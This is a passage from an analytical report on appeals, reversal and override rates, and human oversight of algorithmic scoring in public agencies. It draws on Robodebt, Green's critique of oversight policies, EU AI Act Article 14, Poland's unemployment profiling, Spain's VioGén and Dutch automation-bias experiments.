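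Before Robodebt, officials often asked employers for the records needed to settle such cases. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find payslips themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. If they did not reply or had no payslips, the department could treat the average as their real income. This effectively required recipients to disprove a debt that the department had not established. Even with a clear letter, some could not do so because they had thrown the payslips away or the employer had closed.

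People who disputed a debt had to ask for an internal review before they could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal, ruled that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt, and similar rulings followed. In each of these cases an internal reviewer had already upheld at least part of the debt. Internal review offers little protection when the reviewer follows the same mistaken policy as the original decision-maker.

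The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, criticised the department for neither appealing these rulings nor changing the scheme in response. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, which generally sat in public and published its decisions. The first tier heard these cases in private and did not publish its decisions on them. Someone who won there had their own debt cleared, but other recipients had no easy way to learn of the ruling. The Commission recommended publishing significant first-tier decisions and requiring officials to identify rulings with consequences for policy.

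The department relied on averaging until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that it could not prove a debt this way. By then the department had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

An agency can adopt a rule to prevent this. Under the rule, if the agency loses an appeal for a reason that applies to other cases, it must either challenge the ruling or stop using the method. It must also review the cases it has already decided using that method.

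### What a reversal rate can show

Suppose Dana's agency denies 1,000 claims, 100 of the claimants appeal and 60 of them win. These figures don't show how many of the 1,000 denials were wrong, because 900 claimants did not appeal. A campaigner who says the agency gets 60 percent of its denials wrong is assuming that the error rate was the same among those 900, while an agency that puts the figure at 6 percent is assuming that all 900 were denied correctly.

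If every appeal reached the right answer, 60 of the 100 appealed denials were wrong and 40 were correct. If the other 900 denials were all correct, the share of wrong denials is 60 in 1,000, or 6 percent. If all 900 were wrong, it is 960 in 1,000, or 96 percent. The true share lies between these limits, and the appeals cannot narrow the range. If the appeal body makes mistakes too, even these limits are unreliable.

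The agency could estimate the share of wrong denials by checking a small random sample. Suppose it fully examines 100 of the 900 cases, chosen at random, and finds 10 wrong denials. That suggests about 90 wrong denials among the 900. Adding the 60 reversals brings the total to about 150, or 15 percent. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is probably between 11 and 22 percent.

In practice the range can be even wider than in this example. In 2018 the inspector general of the US health department found that patients and providers had appealed only about 1 percent of denials by private insurers running plans for Medicare, the public health programme mainly for older people. The insurers had reversed about 75 percent of those appealed denials. On these figures alone, the share of all denials that were wrong could be between under 1 percent and over 99 percent. Michigan's 93 percent is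 much stronger evidence about the cases it covers, because the agency re-examined them whether or not the person had appealed.

A low reversal rate is no easier to interpret. George Herald (2024) reported that South African officials had approved about 112,000 of roughly 10 million grant appeals, or about 1 percent. The official in charge of appeals said better data checks had detected and excluded many applicants. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reported that the organisations suing the government called the 99 percent rejection rate a "massive red flag" and argued that the databases had an error rate of 33 percent. The rejection rate alone cannot show which side is right, because appeals that rerun the original checks would mostly fail whether or not those checks were accurate.

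An agency also needs to know why people won their appeals. Dana's lease was already in the file, so a reversal would mean that the reviewer had missed it. If she had not sent the lease until her appeal, the reviewer might have decided reasonably on the evidence available, and the agency should look instead at its address records and its letter. A reversal rate counts both cases the same way, so the appeal body should record the reason for each reversal and whether the evidence was new.

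### Who appeals

Whether people appeal depends only partly on whether the decision was wrong. They are most likely to appeal when they understand the decision, have the means to respond and think they might win.

In the survey by Howson and colleagues, 84 percent of those who had applied for the South African grant said they had appealed at least once, but only 5.3 percent had ever won. The 84 percent figure is very high, though it counts people who had ever appealed, not the share of rejections that led to an appeal. SASSA reassesses people every month, so they have many chances to appeal, and the researchers deliberately sought out people who had gone without the grant.

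Men were less likely to appeal, as were people who had no tertiary education, had little or no internet access, had applied on someone else's phone or had found the application process difficult. An agency that relied on appeals to find its mistakes would therefore hear too little from people who struggle with websites, who may also have been the least able to correct their records in the first place.

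A weak appeal process also discourages people from using it. One person told the researchers they had not appealed because they had heard it "doesn't change anything". The South African official quoted by the George Herald said most people now realised an appeal might not succeed. If fewer people appeal for this reason, the agency's figures may improve even though its decisions have not.

Agencies can make appealing easier by accepting appeals by phone and at offices, and by treating a letter that disputes the facts as an appeal even if it isn't on the right form. They can also correct some decisions without waiting for an appeal. If Dana wins because of an outdated address record, her agency can search for other claims it denied because of a second household and check whether those people really shared a home, so that someone who gave up after the first letter could still get the rent money.

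## Giving reviewers the information, time and authority to disagree

Dana would not have needed to appeal if the first reviewer had read her lease and paid her. Many laws on government scores rely on such reviewers to catch mistakes. Green argues that reviewers mostly can't, and that requiring them to try can do harm.

### Green's case against human oversight

Green surveyed 41 policies (40 in earlier versions of his article). Of these, 23 are laws or bills, eight are official guidance, and ten are documents about risk scores in American criminal justice and child protection. He found them through searches, news stories and academic articles, so his counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide.

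Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine. Fourteen, including all ten American documents, stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input. They suggest that a reviewer should be able to reject a recommendation, understand how the system works and weigh all the relevant information, but they don't define the term precisely.

Green thinks all three approaches fail. A restriction on solely automated decisions changes nothing where an official already has the last word, as in most courts, and elsewhere an agency can get around it with a token approval. Discretion helps only if officials use it well, and he cites experiments in which people followed bad recommendations and rejected good ones. Outside the laboratory, London police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often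 as they actually were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often jailed defendants whom a risk tool had recommended releasing, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. As for meaningful input, reviewers in most of these settings could already reject recommendations, and that power didn't reliably help.

Green argues that the reviewer's job is inherently difficult. An agency adopts a scoring system because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions themselves.

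If human oversight doesn't work, requiring it can make a poor tool look safe. Green's main example is *Loomis*. The court relied on judges' discretion to deal with its doubts about risk scores, but upheld the sentence partly because the score had not changed it. Green finds this circular, because a score is useless if it isn't allowed to affect any sentence, and has to be good enough for that purpose if it is.

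Human oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the people who had used it. The chief said that a detective and a commanding officer had faced discipline, but he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

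Green proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency has to justify a system before using it. The agency first rules out uses that would be wrong however accurate the system was, such as, in his view, facial recognition by police. It then considers how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can decide with little or no human involvement. In other cases, people should use the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

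Under Green's proposal, the agency has to produce that research. He suggests testing the planned form of review on lay people, then on practitioners, and monitoring it once the system is running. The agency must publish its case and may not use the system until the public or an elected body approves. The proposal is modeled partly on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

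### How well the argument holds up

Green's claim that people override badly rests largely on experiments, many of them with lay people making predictions about strangers. Participants often see only a short profile containing the same facts the algorithm used. They are like a reviewer who has Dana's address record but not her lease, so it isn't surprising that they fail to improve on the score. The results are weaker evidence about officials who have information the system lacks.

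The evidence from real courts has a different weakness. When a judge jails someone the tool recommended releasing, nobody can see what that person would have done if free, so nobody can tell whether the override was a mistake. The London finding is firmer because someone can check whether a match is the right person.

Green's argument would be weaker if officials, in their ordinary work, mostly overrode wrong scores and left correct ones alone. He cites one partial example, a study in which child-protection staff in Allegheny County overrode many erroneous scores. An agency could test its reviewers by giving them old claims whose true answers it already knows, some of them with wrong scores.

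Green's claim that oversight legitimises bad tools rests on court rulings and public statements. These show that officials used human review to defend weak systems, but not that they would have dropped those systems without it. His alternative is largely untested, and he accepts that involving the public properly is an open challenge. His point about the burden of proof is harder to dismiss. Even if some officials override well, an agency can't know that its officials do until it has tested them, and Green found no policy that required such a test before a system went into use.

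### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks for

Green could discuss only a draft of the EU's AI Act. Article 14 of the final version requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. The maker either builds safeguards into the system or tells the agency which ones to adopt. This is one of the duties postponed to December 2027 for systems on the Act's high-risk list.

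| What Article 14 says reviewers must be able to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | How anyone would test their understanding |
| Remain aware of automation bias | How much over-reliance is too much |
| Interpret the output correctly | Whether the explanations must improve decisions |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | How much time and effort this may cost them |
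| Stop the system | How many bad cases would justify stopping it |

Few laws name automation bias, but being aware of it may not protect anyone from it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after people had received training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

Article 14 requires two competent people to separately confirm any match made by remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities.

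The agency, not the system's maker, controls many of the things that lead reviewers to defer, such as targets and queue length. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It sets no minimum time per case. An agency could run a course on automation bias, provide a "reject" button, allow fifteen seconds per claim and say that it complied. A regulator could reply that nobody can oversee a system effectively at that speed, but would have to rely on general words such as "effectively" and "support".

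### Designing the reviewer's job

Dana's reviewer can contribute most by looking at what the score leaves out, so the screen should show the address record behind the recommendation, with its date, next to the lease and the landlord's letter. The reviewer should also be able to phone Dana.

How much this helps depends on the question. A reviewer can find out today whether a second household lives in Dana's flat, but not whether a defendant will reoffend. Sargeant and colleagues point out that an official predicting reoffending has no better access to the future than the model has. Officials may still know relevant facts about the present. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around American pretrial services, most of them in Virginia, where officers score defendants before bail hearings. One item on the form is whether the defendant works at least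 20 hours a week. A tax database would miss undeclared work, but one officer told her that he did not care whether the person declared the income, because the question was really about how they spent their time.

Reviewers also need time to use the information they are given. An agency can estimate the minimum by timing experienced officials while they decide similar claims without a score. If those officials need twelve minutes and the agency allows its reviewers three, it is counting on the reviewers to accept most recommendations without reading the file. Allowing a realistic amount of time may use up much of the saving that justified buying the system.

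Spatola argues that time pressure and productivity targets make it rational for officials to defer to the system. He also reports that, in his own research, systems that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, which then made people worse at noticing even obvious errors. An agency that tests its reviewers only in the first week may therefore overestimate how well they catch errors.

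The agency can also ask reviewers for a first judgement before showing them the score. Dana's reviewer would read the file, record "pay", and only then see the 35 percent. Green cites two studies in which such prompts improved the decisions people made with algorithms. This method records the reviewer's view before the score can influence it, but it takes longer because the reviewer must work through every file. An agency short of staff could limit it to recommendations that would stop someone's money.

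In studies that Green cites, explanations led people to trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong, and in one case even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Showing people a model's inner workings made them worse at detecting its errors. Spatola describes a Stanford University analysis that found explanations could reduce over-reliance mainly when checking them was easier than doing the task unaided and when people had a reason to check. Unlike "Address history added 12 points", the explanation "Our records show a second household at this address, last updated three years ago" would meet the first condition, because the reviewer can compare it with the lease.

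Some systems could warn the reviewer when a prediction is uncertain. Sargeant and colleagues analyse a version that does this with a yellow flag. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a probability *p* is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). Entropy is highest, at 1, when the probability is 50 percent, and falls to 0 when the probability is 0 or 100 percent. Dana's score of 35 percent has an entropy of 0.93, while a score of 5 percent has an entropy of 0.29. If the agency flagged predictions with an entropy of 0.9 or more, the flag would appear on scores between about 32 and 68 percent.

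Dana would get a flag under this rule, but partly by luck. The model does not detect that her address record is out of date. If the same bad record had pushed her score to 95 percent, the reviewer would have seen no warning. A claim scoring exactly 30 percent would also go unflagged, at 0.88, even though the agency's recommendation changes at that score. An agency that wants reviewers to look harder at borderline cases should base the warning on distance from its own threshold.

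Hiding uncertain scores makes sense only if officials judge those cases better alone, and Sargeant and colleagues think that assumption is often unwarranted. Officials may also draw conclusions from a missing score. Riley found that judges in Virginia may take one as a sign that the defendant refused to cooperate, although pretrial officers told her that jail staff sometimes never offered the interview. For legal reasons, Sargeant and colleagues prefer warnings to hiding scores, but they say it is uncertain whether warnings improve decisions. Both methods may affect some groups more than others, because models tend to be less certain about people who are poorly represented in their data.

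Reviewers are also more exposed to blame if they wrongly override the system than if they wrongly follow it. If Dana's reviewer pays her and the claim turns out to be fraudulent, the file will show that an official rejected a warning, whereas a reviewer who wrongly withholds her rent will be on record as having followed the system. An agency can reduce this imbalance by promising not to discipline anyone for a reasoned override that turns out badly, and by examining wrongly upheld decisions just as closely. The case for such a promise rests more on reasoning about incentives than on trials.

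### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. According to the group, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change their minds after rejecting a recommendation than after accepting one.

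The training materials mention recommendations about deportation, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, which allowed EU citizens to stay in the UK after Brexit. The Home Office would not say exactly which decisions the tool covers, arguing that migrants could use the information to game the system. The UK's information regulator, the ICO, ruled that the Home Office could keep the remaining redactions. The account of the procedure therefore rests on a campaign group's reading of incomplete documents. It is specific enough to take seriously, but it does not show how often officials accept wrong recommendations.

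Having to explain each rejection still gives officials a reason to accept recommendations. If an explanation takes four minutes, an official who rejects ten recommendations in a day has 40 fewer minutes for other cases than a colleague who accepts them all. Many probation agencies also require a supervisor's approval for an override.

Abolishing the explanations would be a mistake, because an agency needs them to find out what is wrong with its data or its score. It could instead ask officials for a short reason, such as which document they relied on, whether they follow the score or override it. Making open disagreement laborious can also lead officials to disagree covertly. Virginia's pretrial officers must justify a formal override to the court in writing, and many pretrial workers told Riley that they also influenced results informally, in ways they knew would change the score's inputs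 or outputs. An agency can learn little from such disagreement when it looks like ordinary data entry.

### When the reviewer's employer gains from a refusal

Money can influence a review even if accepting and rejecting take the same effort. The American Medicare programme has been testing WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states since January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help check whether selected treatments, such as certain skin substitutes and nerve stimulators, meet Medicare's coverage rules. A provider can ask for approval in advance; otherwise, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

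The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, says that licensed clinicians, not machines, make the final decision whenever a treatment fails to meet the rules. It does not promise this for approvals, so the human check applies where a mistake could deny a patient treatment. But the companies supply the clinicians, and CMS pays each company a share of the spending its reviews prevent. If the share were 10 percent, a company could earn up to $2,000 by refusing a $20,000 treatment and nothing by approving it.

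CMS tries to offset this by adjusting the payments based on quality measures. Providers can also resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and they can appeal if Medicare later denies the claim. These protections depend partly on patients or providers persisting, and they rarely appealed denials by private Medicare plans.

The payment rule doesn't prove that the clinicians refuse treatments wrongly. To find out whether they do, CMS could ask independent clinicians to re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody challenged. It could also remove the incentive by paying the company a fixed fee per review, whatever its clinician decides.

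## Measuring whether officials rely too much on a score

Suppose Dana's agency now gives its reviewers the whole file, twelve minutes per claim and a promise not to punish a reasoned override. It wants to know whether they still defer too much. The agency already has the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change. This takes almost no effort to collect because the software logs every change, but the agency can't tell from it whether reviewers defer too much.

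### What a 2 percent override rate can mean

Agencies with the same override rate can differ greatly in how well their reviewers catch errors. Suppose two agencies each issue 1,000 recommendations and reviewers at each change 20, an override rate of 2 percent. At the first agency, only 20 recommendations are wrong, and the reviewers change exactly those. At the second, 200 are wrong, and the reviewers, who rarely open a file, reject 20 more or less at random. On average, only four of those 20 deserved rejection, so the reviewers leave 196 mistakes in place and add 16 of their own, and 212 people get the wrong decision.

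To work out the minimum share of recommendations that were wrong but still went through, an agency needs to compare the override rate with the results of a random audit, a full check of cases drawn by chance. If the audit finds that 10 percent of recommendations are wrong and reviewers change only 2 percent, then at least 8 percent were wrong and went through, even if every override was right.

Between 2014 and 2019, software in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. It used eight facts from the register, such as age and length of unemployment, and sixteen answers that a counsellor entered during an interview. It gave the answers points and proposed a profile. Counsellors could change the profile, but did so in well under 2 percent of cases. Roughly a third of people ended up in profile III. The job centres offered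 them almost nothing, and they had no right to appeal.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, quote a ministry figure that counsellors changed the proposed profile in 0.58 percent of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by a researcher who studied the system, puts the early rate at just under 1 in 100. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, say only that the rate was below 4 percent, which is consistent with both figures.

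The counsellors' working conditions make it plausible that they never checked the profiles. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The average interview that December took 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less. Counsellors had to type a justification to reject a profile but not to accept one, and the software displayed a reminder that it recorded every change. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

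Yet 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. This is consistent with the override rate of 0.58 percent, which comes to between one and two changes per counsellor if each counsellor profiled 234 people once each. About half the counsellors therefore knew how to override the system and had at some point thought it worth doing.

Much of the counsellors' disagreement was also missing from the statistics. The 22 possible answers to a question about why the person had difficulty taking up work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. Counsellors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that they entered a homeless person under another answer, such as "too much competition" or health restrictions. Another strategy was to make sure that such a person ended up in profile III whatever the automated result. When a counsellor chooses answers to get the profile she wants,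 she overrules the system, but the software records that she upheld its decision.

A national average also hides differences between offices and people. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, reports that many clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker. Others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) describes how policy, organisation, professionalism and technology shaped oversight of the Polish tool, along with the individual official's psychology. An agency with a low override rate should therefore examine caseloads and software before training staff about automation bias.

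Even a perfect record of disagreement with the Polish profiles would have been hard to judge, because there was no correct profile to compare each one with. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur obtained internal ministry documents showing that officials had tuned the formula to put about 60 percent of people in profile II and 20 percent in each of the others, without estimating anyone's chances of finding work. Since nobody knew how many of the proposed profiles were wrong, nobody could tell whether a disagreement rate of 0.58 percent was too low.

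The ministry later quietly changed the target proportions to 15, 70 and 15 percent. It estimated that this affected the classification of more than 10 percent of unemployed people, far more than counsellors ever changed through overrides. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system because a regulation, rather than the statute, specified the personal data it used. The government withdrew the system in 2019.

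Since 2007, Spanish police have used VioGén, an interior ministry system, to assess the risk to women who report abuse by partners or former partners. An officer fills in a form and the system proposes a risk level, which determines how much protection the police give the woman. A mistake can lead to her death. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the proposed level in about 95 percent of cases.

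Officers could raise the level but not lower it. They had no way to record that they thought a level was too high, so the 5 percent of cases they changed includes only those where they thought it was too low. It is also hard to tell from the outcomes who was right, because if an officer raises the level and nothing happens to the woman, the extra protection may have been unnecessary or may have worked. In January 2025 the ministry introduced a revised version that dropped the lowest level, "no appreciable risk". Officers no longer receive that recommendation, so the override rate could change even if they work as before.

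### Planting wrong advice

A better test gives officials cases whose right answers are known and attaches wrong advice to some of them. It then compares the mistakes officials make with advice to the mistakes they make on the same cases without it. Dana's agency could use old claims that it has since investigated fully. Half should be clean, like Dana's, and half should contain a serious error. The wrong advice would be to withhold payment on the clean claims and to pay the others, so the test would cover both wrong flags and missing ones.

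The agency then decides by lot whether a reviewer sees a given file with no recommendation, a wrong one or a right one. No reviewer sees the same file twice. The harm done by wrong advice is

excess error = P(official wrong given wrong advice) − P(official wrong given no advice)

where P stands for the probability, estimated by the share of reviews. Suppose the results are as follows.

| What the reviewer sees | Reviews | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
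|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| Wrong recommendation | 300 | 117 | 39% |
| Right recommendation | 300 | 24 | 8% |

The excess error is 39 − 15 = 24 percentage points. Subtracting the 15 percent removes mistakes that reviewers would have made anyway, because they were careless or the file was confusing. Of the 117 wrong decisions, the agency can attribute about 72 to the advice. Allowing for sampling error, the true excess is probably between 17 and 31 points, or a wider range if a few reviewers decided most of the files.

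The matching measure for wrongly rejecting good advice is P(official wrong given right advice), here 8 percent. It should also be compared with 15 percent, the error rate reviewers would have if they ignored the recommendations completely. At 8 percent, good advice prevented nearly half of the mistakes they would otherwise have made. A figure above 15 percent would mean that reviewers distrusted the system so much that correct advice pushed them towards the wrong answer.

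With both measures, the agency can estimate whether the score helps. If 10 percent of its recommendations are wrong, then among 1,000 claims the reviewers will make 72 mistakes on the 900 with correct recommendations and 39 on the 100 with wrong ones. That is 111 mistakes, compared with 150 without the score. If 30 percent are wrong, the total rises to 173, and the agency would do better to switch the score off. With these error rates, the score stops helping once about 23 percent of recommendations are wrong.

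In the same example, an agency that followed every recommendation would make 100 mistakes, compared with 111 after human review. The reviewers override 133 recommendations, or 13 percent, which an auditor might take for healthy independence, but 72 of those overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one. Green worries about this possibility, which an agency can't detect by counting overrides. These figures assume that the claims the score gets wrong are no harder for people than the rest. Where reviewers have a lease that the model lacks, those claims may well be easier for them, and review would look better.

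Mistakes planted to test reviewers should resemble the score's real ones. A fair test might use an outdated address that pushes a clean claim's score to 35 percent. If the test instead changes a score from 5 to 95 percent for no reason, the reviewer may reject it as absurd and then catch none of the plausible errors that follow.

The agency also has to keep wrong advice about as rare in the test as it normally is. If half the recommendations are wrong, reviewers will soon notice and start checking everything. But the rarer wrong advice is, the longer the test takes. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, getting 300 reviews with wrong advice takes 3,000 reviews with advice, or 600 hours at twelve minutes each. A smaller test with 100 reviews in each of the two groups being compared would need 200 hours for the advised reviews and would measure the excess error to within about 12 percentage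 points, which is enough to detect a large problem.

Reviewers will probably be more careful in a special exercise than on a busy workday. The agency can therefore mix the planted files into the ordinary queue, provided it tells staff that some files are tests and makes sure no real payment depends on them.

The same design works for a language-model assistant that summarises files instead of scoring them. Dana's reviewer might get a fluent half-page that contains nothing false but leaves out the lease. Because the summary makes no recommendation to override, the agency could not calculate an override rate. It could instead give some reviewers the file alone, some a complete summary and some a summary that omits the decisive document. It would then compare how often each group wrongly withholds the rent, and record whether the reviewers opened the file.

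### From cockpits to courtrooms

Early research on automation bias used this kind of comparison. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students performed a simulated flight task, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid and others with only the instruments. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than students without it did. They also followed its wrong recommendations even though the instruments, which were always correct, contradicted it. Like the later prescribing experiment with its alerts switched off, this one had a known right answer and a group without advice. But the students' task had little in common with the work of an official who knows the rules on rent support and has a queue of claimants.

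Ben Green and Yiling Chen used a task closer to government work in experiments published in 2019. Members of the public read short descriptions of defendants and predicted whether they would reoffend, with or without a risk score. Participants followed the score more when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (2022), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc object that participants in such studies had no other evidence that contradicted the score, so those who followed it weren't ignoring a warning. They also object that comparing people who see a score with people who get no advice can't show whether people are responding to the algorithm or to expert advice in general. They designed three experiments in the Netherlands to address both problems.

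### Three Dutch experiments

Participants played members of a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by the personnel officer and a score that predicted her future performance. The scores ranged from 4 to 8 on a scale of 1 to 10. The evaluations and scores always conflicted, because the teacher with the lowest score had a good or mixed evaluation and a different teacher had the worst one. Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and half that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores had proved 95 percent accurate.

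The first two experiments, in early 2020, used members of the public, who can serve on Dutch school boards. The third, in February 2021, used civil servants from ministries, local government, the police and other public bodies. The table shows how many participants followed the score by dismissing the lowest-scoring teacher.

| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the human experts |
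|---|---|---|---|
| First | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Second | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Third | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences in the first two experiments could be due to chance. In the third, civil servants followed the algorithm clearly less often than they followed the experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this mainly to the childcare benefits scandal, which involved a discriminatory risk algorithm and had brought down the Dutch government weeks earlier. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller, 6.9 against 8.8 percent, and no longer statistically significant. This supports their explanation, though people who follow the news about government algorithms may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

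Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no automation bias. This conclusion follows from their definition of automation bias as following an algorithm more than a human expert when other evidence contradicts both. If 90 percent of participants in each group had followed the score, the comparison would still have found no difference, even though nearly everyone would have disregarded the written evaluation. The comparison can detect extra deference to a machine, but not deference that people give equally to machines and consultants. If Dana's reviewer defers to any official-looking number, she loses her rent whether the number came from an algorithm or a consultant.

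Even without a group that saw no scores, the experiments set an upper limit on over-reliance. In the first experiment, the algorithm's score increased dismissals of the lowest-scoring teacher by at most 11.5 percentage points, and by that much only if nobody in the group would have dismissed that teacher without seeing the scores. The effect was probably well below that limit, because 11.2 percent of the same group dismissed the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. Most participants did not obey the algorithm, which is a stronger finding than the comparison with the experts.

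It is harder to say whether the few who followed the score were wrong. The scenario had no correct answer, and someone who believed the claim of 95 percent accuracy could reasonably prefer the score to one personnel officer's opinion. The task also made deference unusually unlikely, because participants made only one decision, had never used the system, and saw the contrary evidence in the same small table as the score. An official who has seen a system get hundreds of cases right, and would have to open another document to find the one it got wrong, is probably more likely to defer. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also expect that deference could grow as people repeatedly use a system that performs well.

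The comparison with human experts is still useful to a government deciding whether to replace a consultant's rating with an algorithm's. On this evidence, officials would not defer more to the algorithm. Finding out whether they defer too much would require cases with a known answer and an added group that saw only the written evaluations.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

The second and third experiments also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Some participants saw the lowest score beside a typical Dutch surname, and others saw it beside El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The analysis included only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second experiment and 1,203 in the third.

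| Experiment and source of the score | Dismissed when the name was Dutch | Dismissed when the name was El Amrani |
|---|---|---|
| Second, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Second, human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Third, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Third, human experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across the second experiment, participants dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher in 12.3 percent of cases when she was called El Amrani and in 8.6 percent when she had a Dutch name. If the name made no difference, a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. Researchers more often count gaps in either direction, which raises the figure to about 8 percent, so the evidence that the name mattered is suggestive at best.

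Nearly all of the gap comes from participants who thought humans had produced the scores, although the paper's title refers to selective adherence to algorithmic advice. Among those who saw an algorithm's score, the gap was one percentage point. The experiment was too small to establish that the two groups really differed, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report the combined result. But the experiment offers almost no evidence of a stereotype effect for algorithmic advice alone.

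This result is also hard to interpret because the study had no group without scores. Participants may have given the score more weight because it fitted a stereotype, or they may have been readier to dismiss a teacher called El Amrani whatever her score. The first would be a concern about how officials use advice, while the second would be ordinary discrimination, which can occur without an algorithm. Asking some participants to decide from the written evaluations alone would help to distinguish the two explanations.

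Civil servants dismissed El Amrani less often than someone with a Dutch name, in 5.0 percent of cases against 8.3 percent, which is the opposite of what the theory predicted. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them alert to discrimination. They also suggest that some civil servants may have given the answer they thought they should, because a survey panel linked to the government had invited them. Neither explanation is much help in predicting what the same people would do two years later with a real file and no researcher involved.

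An agency running its own test can check whether wrong advice misleads reviewers more for some claimants than for others. It can vary the name on otherwise identical planted files and calculate how much wrong advice raises the error rate for each name. If the increase is 20 percentage points when the claimant is called Jansen and 35 when she is called El Amrani, reviewers are protecting El Amrani less. Results from the no-advice group show how much of any difference in outcomes exists without the score.

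### Asking the officials

Some researchers have asked frontline officials how they use these tools. In *From satisficing to artificing* (2021), Thea Snow reported on in-depth interviews about algorithmic decision tools in the public sector. The officials usually combined the tool's output with their own judgement and rarely deferred to it. Some ignored the tool. How they used it seemed to depend partly on how well they understood it, whether they saw any value in it and whether they had been able to suggest changes.

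This evidence helps counter the assumption that anyone who sees a score will obey it, but it is weaker evidence that officials catch errors. People who defer to a score may not notice that they do, and few professionals like to describe themselves as following a computer. An official can also sincerely weigh a score against her own judgement and still rely on it too much when it is wrong.

Interviews are a better way to find out what a test should contain. The Polish researchers learned about the homeless people filed under "too much competition" from counsellors, because the software had recorded nothing unusual. Dana's agency could ask its reviewers which address records they have stopped trusting and which flags they no longer check, then plant its wrong recommendations in those cases.

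## Trials of risk scores with child-protection staff

An agency has to test its risk score and its officials together, because it can't work out their combined accuracy from how accurate each is alone. Suppose a score is right in 80 of 100 cases and an official working alone is right in 75. If they are wrong in different cases, an official who always knew whether to trust the score or their own judgment could get all 100 right, while one who always chose wrongly would get 55. If the official alone would be wrong in every case the score gets wrong, plus five more, the two together will be right in 75 to 80 cases, whichever the official trusts.

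Dana's agency can do this with old claims whose answers it already knows. In child protection, what happens to a child after a report depends partly on how staff respond, so old files rarely contain a clear right answer. Researchers have instead studied staff handling real reports. One group used a fault that had displayed wrong scores, and others showed staff the scores for only a random selection of families.

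### The tool in Allegheny County

When someone calls Allegheny County's hotline about a child, a worker either screens the report in, which sends an investigator to the family, or screens it out. The law requires an investigation of some reports, such as those of sexual abuse, and leaves the rest to the worker's discretion. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County's Child Welfare Office* (2019) puts the discretionary share at 79 percent in 2017. The worker has the caller's account and hundreds of items of data about the family, which are hard to use systematically during a busy shift.

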